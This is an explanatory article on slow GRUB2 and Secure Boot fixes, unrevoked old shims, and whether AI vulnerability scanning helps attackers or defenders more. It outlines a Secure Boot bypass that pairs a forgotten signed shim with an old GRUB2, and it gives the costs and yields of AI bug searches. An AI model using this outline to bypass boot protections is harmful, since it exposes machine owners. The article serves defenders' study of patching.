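In April 2026, Debian still listed the HFS flaw as unfixed in versions 11 and 12. Its security team had marked the flaw as a "minor issue" that did not need its own security advisory, so the medium score affected how Debian handled it. By mid-2026, Debian had fixes for both versions. *DLA-4685-1*, a long-term-support update, covered all 21 of the February CVEs in Debian 11. The last entry in the table comes from Freexian's *ELA-1783-1 grub2 security update* (2026), which covers the same 21.

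The delay was partly due to caution, because a regression (a fault introduced by an earlier change) in a bootloader can leave a computer unable to start, and the owner then can't download the next update. *Accepted grub2 2.06-13+deb12u2 (source) into oldstable-proposed-updates*, Debian's notice for Debian 12, lists further patches for regressions in the ext and XFS code.

These dates mark when a fix became available. The patch gap on a particular machine lasts until somebody installs it.

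### Revoking the old copies

The maintainers also had to revoke the old signed copies of GRUB2. Microsoft wrote that they were updating the version numbers in SBAT and working with manufacturers on entries for dbx, the firmware's own revocation list. But Kiper announced, "This time UEFI revocation list (dbx) will not be used". The maintainers' statement is more reliable for the vulnerable copies of GRUB2. Microsoft may have been referring to old shims, which it mentions in the same sentence as dbx.

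Setje-Eilers promised in February that a new shim would follow with the revocations. By 19 March 2025, shim's *SbatLevel_Variable.txt* (2025) had an entry that raised the minimum version number for GRUB2 to 5. Before enforcing this minimum, distributors had to ship a fixed GRUB2 with the number 5, as Red Hat's *Bump grub sbat* task did for Enterprise Linux 9.7. If the minimum took effect too early, the shim would reject even a repaired GRUB2 that still had the old number, and the machine would not boot. After some NTFS flaws in 2023, the shim developers held back a revocation because some distributors had not yet shipped updated packages.

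Linux distributions were slow to adopt the fixes. *Shim bootloader updated, impacting secure boot for ARM64* (Lukoshko, 2026) announced AlmaLinux's move to shim 16.1 only in February 2026. Debian (2026) raised the minimum for GRUB to 5 in its development version on 3 April, with the comment "Let's block the older GRUB binaries which we know are problematic." In October 2025, Oracle (2025) set its new shim's automatic revocations to a level from 2021, which the shim project's list describes as "no revocations". Administrators can apply newer revocations by hand, but if they don't, a machine may go on accepting a vulnerable GRUB2 long after the fix.

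Marco Benatto of Red Hat, who has handled Secure Boot flaws since BootHole, wrote in June 2026 that some fixes require many new shims, each of which needs review and a signature. He added that the work must not leave users' machines unbootable. The 14 days of secrecy that the distributors' private mailing list allows would not be enough. Benatto was writing about an unrelated report that Red Hat's developers had dismissed, in an exchange that Solar Designer (2026) published in *AI slop "Combined chain advisory"*.

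Microsoft has been just as careful with its own software. Its *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* describes protections against a Secure Boot bypass that Windows updates have included since July 2024. They are off by default because revoking old boot managers could cause problems on some devices.

### Eleven forgotten shims

SBAT revocations only work if the shim checks them, and shims older than version 15.3 don't. In February 2026 the security company ESET reported eleven such shims, all at version 0.9 or below, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes how an attacker could copy one to a machine together with an old GRUB2 that the shim trusts. The shim would start that GRUB2 regardless of the minimum version stored on the machine. The attack worked on any machine that trusted Microsoft's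 2011 third-party certificate, including Windows PCs.

ESET demonstrated this with a shim from Oracle Linux and the copy of GRUB2 on an Oracle Linux 7.1 installation disc. That copy's multiboot2 command loads an unsigned kernel even with Secure Boot on, so the attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory. Until these shims were off the trusted list, an attacker with administrator rights had an easier way past Secure Boot than any of the flaws Bar Or reported.

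Revoking the shims required adding a hash for each one to dbx. ESET reported the shims to the CERT Coordination Center on 16 February. The parties planned to revoke them on 19 May but postponed the revocation to 9 June, 16 weeks after the report, when Microsoft sent out the new dbx entries. Many of the weaknesses were far older than the report. The shim project had fixed one of them about a decade earlier without giving it a CVE. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) blames Microsoft for failing to revoke the shims once their vulnerabilities were known.

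Microsoft's 2011 certificate expired on 27 June 2026, but Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, so firmware that trusts the certificate will keep accepting old shims unless dbx lists them. Since 2017, volunteers have reviewed new shims in public before Microsoft signs them. Earlier shims have no public review record, and according to ESET, nobody can reliably say how many of them are still trusted.

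## Does AI bug-finding of this kind help defenders or attackers more?

Microsoft's post argues that AI will help defenders keep up if they share what they learn. Attackers will use AI to scale up their usual methods, and Microsoft expects defenders to counter this by finding and fixing flaws faster. Bar Or's team shared its findings with GRUB2's maintainers and then with two other projects that had similar mistakes.

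Both slow discovery and the delays that followed it left these machines exposed. Some Debian users waited more than a year for fixes that already existed, and revoking the old bootloaders took even longer. For bootloaders, AI bug-finding probably helps attackers more in the months after a fix comes out. Over several years it may help defenders more, provided that the fixes reach people's machines.

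In a short post titled *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "Nothing major here" because the flaws weren't exploitable "out of the box". He was still impressed that an AI system could find them at all, and expected such systems to improve.

In the comments, Adam Shostack, who has written a book on threat modelling, asked about the false-positive rate and whether Microsoft had also run ordinary static analysis. He put the rate at 80% for the one file Microsoft described, but Microsoft counted only three of the five issues (60%) as false positives and a fourth as unexploitable. Microsoft had used CodeQL, a static analysis tool, but did not say what it would have found alone. Another reader, TimH, worried that states would search popular open-source libraries with AI before the maintainers did, because states have more resources.

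### The same search serves both sides

GRUB2's source code is public, so an attacker could have given a language model the same prompts that Bar Or's team used. But attackers and defenders have to do different things with the answer.

A defender can fix a flaw once, in the original project, and every later version built from that code is protected. Developers can also scan new code before they release it, when outsiders haven't seen it. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, so if developers remove them faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually have trouble finding any.

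Attackers, however, need only one exploitable flaw. They don't have to persuade a maintainer that it is real, write a patch that breaks nothing else or wait for distributors to test the patch. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can look for the same mistake in other projects, as Microsoft's researchers did with U-Boot and Barebox. Sometimes they don't need a new flaw, as ESET pointed out about the unrevoked shims.

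In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe present a model of software vulnerabilities in which growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender immediately fixes every flaw they find. The attacker succeeds if they find at least one flaw the defender missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

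| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When an attacker and a defender both search with weak tools, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools initially give the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. The defender leaves few flaws for the attacker to find only when both searches are nearly complete. GRUB2 was probably far from that point in early 2025, since several people were still finding basic arithmetic errors in it.

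If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender in this example. But that benefit would depend on who finds the flaws first and how quickly fixes arrive.

### When faster discovery doesn't help

Defenders can't fix everything immediately. The next example, also with invented numbers, follows one flaw on one machine. AI speeds up the defender's search and helps attackers turn the published fix into a working attack, but it doesn't change how long the machine's owner takes to install the update.

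| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defender finds the flaw | Day 60 | Day 10 |
| Maintainers publish the fix | Day 90 | Day 40 |
| Attackers have a working exploit | Day 120 | Day 43 |
| Owner installs the fix | Day 210 | Day 160 |
| Time exposed to that exploit | 90 days | 117 days |

The machine is safe 50 days sooner, but it spends 27 more days exposed to anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix. Whether the owner is better off depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw on their own. The earlier fix helps if they were already close, but if nobody else would have looked at that code for years, publishing the fix may have created most of the danger.

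Faster installation would change the result. An owner who installs the fix 14 days after publication is never exposed to the exploit in the first case, and for only 11 days in the second.

### Who can afford the search?

Bar Or's team used a commercial service built on large models. A year later, Rallo (2026) did a similar job with a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a gaming PC. Rallo's report to U-Boot's maintainers, *security findings in U-Boot network stack, squashfs, and fastboot (follow-up)*, describes a scan with Foil, an AI code scanner that Rallo had developed. Foil's model had extra training on typical vulnerabilities in C and C++. The scan covered 375 functions in 10 minutes and produced 28 findings, nine of which Rallo confirmed by hand.

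That is less than two seconds per function, so the search itself took very little time. Most of the work was checking the 28 findings, as it had been for Bar Or's team. One of the flaws Rallo reported was 60 lines away from a similar one that the security firm Trail of Bits had found by fuzzing and fixed in February. An attacker who read that fix could have searched the surrounding code in the same way.

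Rallo made the scanner freely available but held back the C and C++ model, fearing that somebody would use it as a weapon. Withholding the model may not delay a capable attacker for long, because small models are easy to obtain and public databases contain thousands of known vulnerabilities to train them on.

Larger models cost more but are still cheap by the standards of security research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's figures for a search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug, which works out at a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the old bug cost under $50, but Anthropic pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A criminal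 group could easily pay for such a search, while a volunteer project might need a sponsor.

Anthropic did not release its model Claude Mythos Preview for general use. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but only until attackers get a model of similar ability.

Companies with private source code have a more lasting advantage, which GRUB2's maintainers lack because their code is public. Outsiders can study the compiled Windows program, but they can't normally read its source code, and Microsoft notes that this code is also absent from the training data of ordinary language models. Since the bootloader work, Microsoft has built MDASH, a system in which many AI agents search code together, and *Beyond the benchmark* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the company's Windows, Azure and identity teams using it in their regular security work.

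### From 59 reports to 38 fixes

MDASH does much of the checking that Bar Or's team had to do by hand. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft’s New AI Bug Hunter Finds 16 Windows Vulnerabilities*, some of MDASH's agents argue for and against each suspected flaw, and others build an input that triggers it.

Microsoft's FORGE Lab also used MDASH on the Linux kernel, which is open source. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports to the kernel's developers, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 merged fixes. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary local user full control of the machine. The exploits proved that some of the flaws were dangerous, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first, but they are also what an attacker would want to produce with such a system.

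It is tempting to put these results in a row and read them as a measure of progress:

| Search | What the total counts | Successes | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot on one file, 2025 | The model's five most pressing issues | 1 of 5 | People found it exploitable |
| Rallo's scan of U-Boot | All raw findings | 9 of 28 | Rallo confirmed it by hand |
| FORGE Lab on Linux | Reports sent to developers | 38 fixes from 59 reports | Developers merged a fix |
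| MDASH on a test driver | Flaws planted on purpose | 21 of 21 | The system found the planted flaw |

The figures are 20%, 32%, 64% and 100%, but they measure different things. Copilot's five issues came from a longer list that the model had already narrowed down, while Rallo counted everything the scanner produced. The FORGE Lab's total leaves out any findings the researchers rejected before contacting the developers. Bar Or's team required a flaw to be exploitable, whereas developers may merge a fix for a bug that no attacker could use.

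Of the four cases, only the test driver had a known number of flaws. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws and reported no false positives. But planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, and the driver, which was written for job interviews, is much simpler than Linux.

### Two companies found the same flaw

The best test of what happens after discovery is a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's researchers found the flaw in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September, working only from the source code. The flaw dated from 2008 and affected machines that start up over a network. In a lab test, Google's team used it to start an unsigned operating system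 with Secure Boot still on.

About four months passed between the two discoveries. If a second company could find the flaw in that time, an attacker with a comparable model might have done so too. This makes long embargoes riskier, because the people keeping a flaw secret can't assume that only they know about it. It also makes fixing flaws more worthwhile, because each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers would have found.

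This is a single case, though, and there were good reasons to look in that part of the code. Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024. In February 2026, EDK II's developers ranked the package as their most important one without a maintainer. Two teams looking for firmware flaws were more likely to both search there than in a random part of the project.

Google and Anthropic had arranged to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, about eight months after Google found it. That plan failed in September, when the firmware company AMI publicly proposed a fix that described the flaw in detail, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). The project published its own advisory in October, with a severity score of 9.5 out of 10.

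The fix went into EDK II on 15 October, but each hardware maker then had to build it into its own firmware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that the server maker HPE dated its corrected versions 11 to 13 November, about four weeks later. Other firmware was still arriving in December, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

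Attackers had less to wait for. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), three public code repositories reportedly contained exploits for the flaw by 2 December, although nobody had reported a real attack. The danger is also limited because an attacker has to reach a machine during the short time it is booting over the network.

Anthropic's model did help with the repair by writing a fix, tests, versions of the patch for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. The company's researchers checked them before sending the fix to the maintainers. This help is valuable for a package with no maintainer of its own. But hardware makers still had to release the firmware, and server owners had to install it.

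### More reports than maintainers can handle

Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who fix them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos Preview that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential bugs the model had found. Anthropic was disclosing flaws privately, so outsiders didn't automatically learn about the rest, but anyone with a similar model could still find some of them.

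The pressure on maintainers is clearest in the Linux kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that releases fixed roughly 500 CVEs each for much of the Linux 6 series, and that Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. The article attributes the rise mainly to people searching the code with AI, not to the code getting worse. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of 648 recent patches, or roughly 216 to 324 for people to review, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications.

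A large number of CVEs can include few or no emergencies. Sultan (2026) assessed 481 CVEs in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* and concluded that none generally called for an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups. So the FORGE Lab's eight working exploits are better evidence of the value of its work than its 33 CVEs. A large volume of minor reports can even help attackers if it delays the review of a serious one.

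AI can also do some of the repair work. In one part of the kernel, AI wrote more fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. But somebody has to review those fixes, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who quit because poor AI-written patches were wasting too much time. Maintainers gain from an AI-written patch only if checking it takes less time than writing their own.

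Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, moved its stable release updates to a two-week cycle because AI was finding so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). This shortens the wait for fixes to ordinary software, but bootloaders and firmware are harder to update that often.
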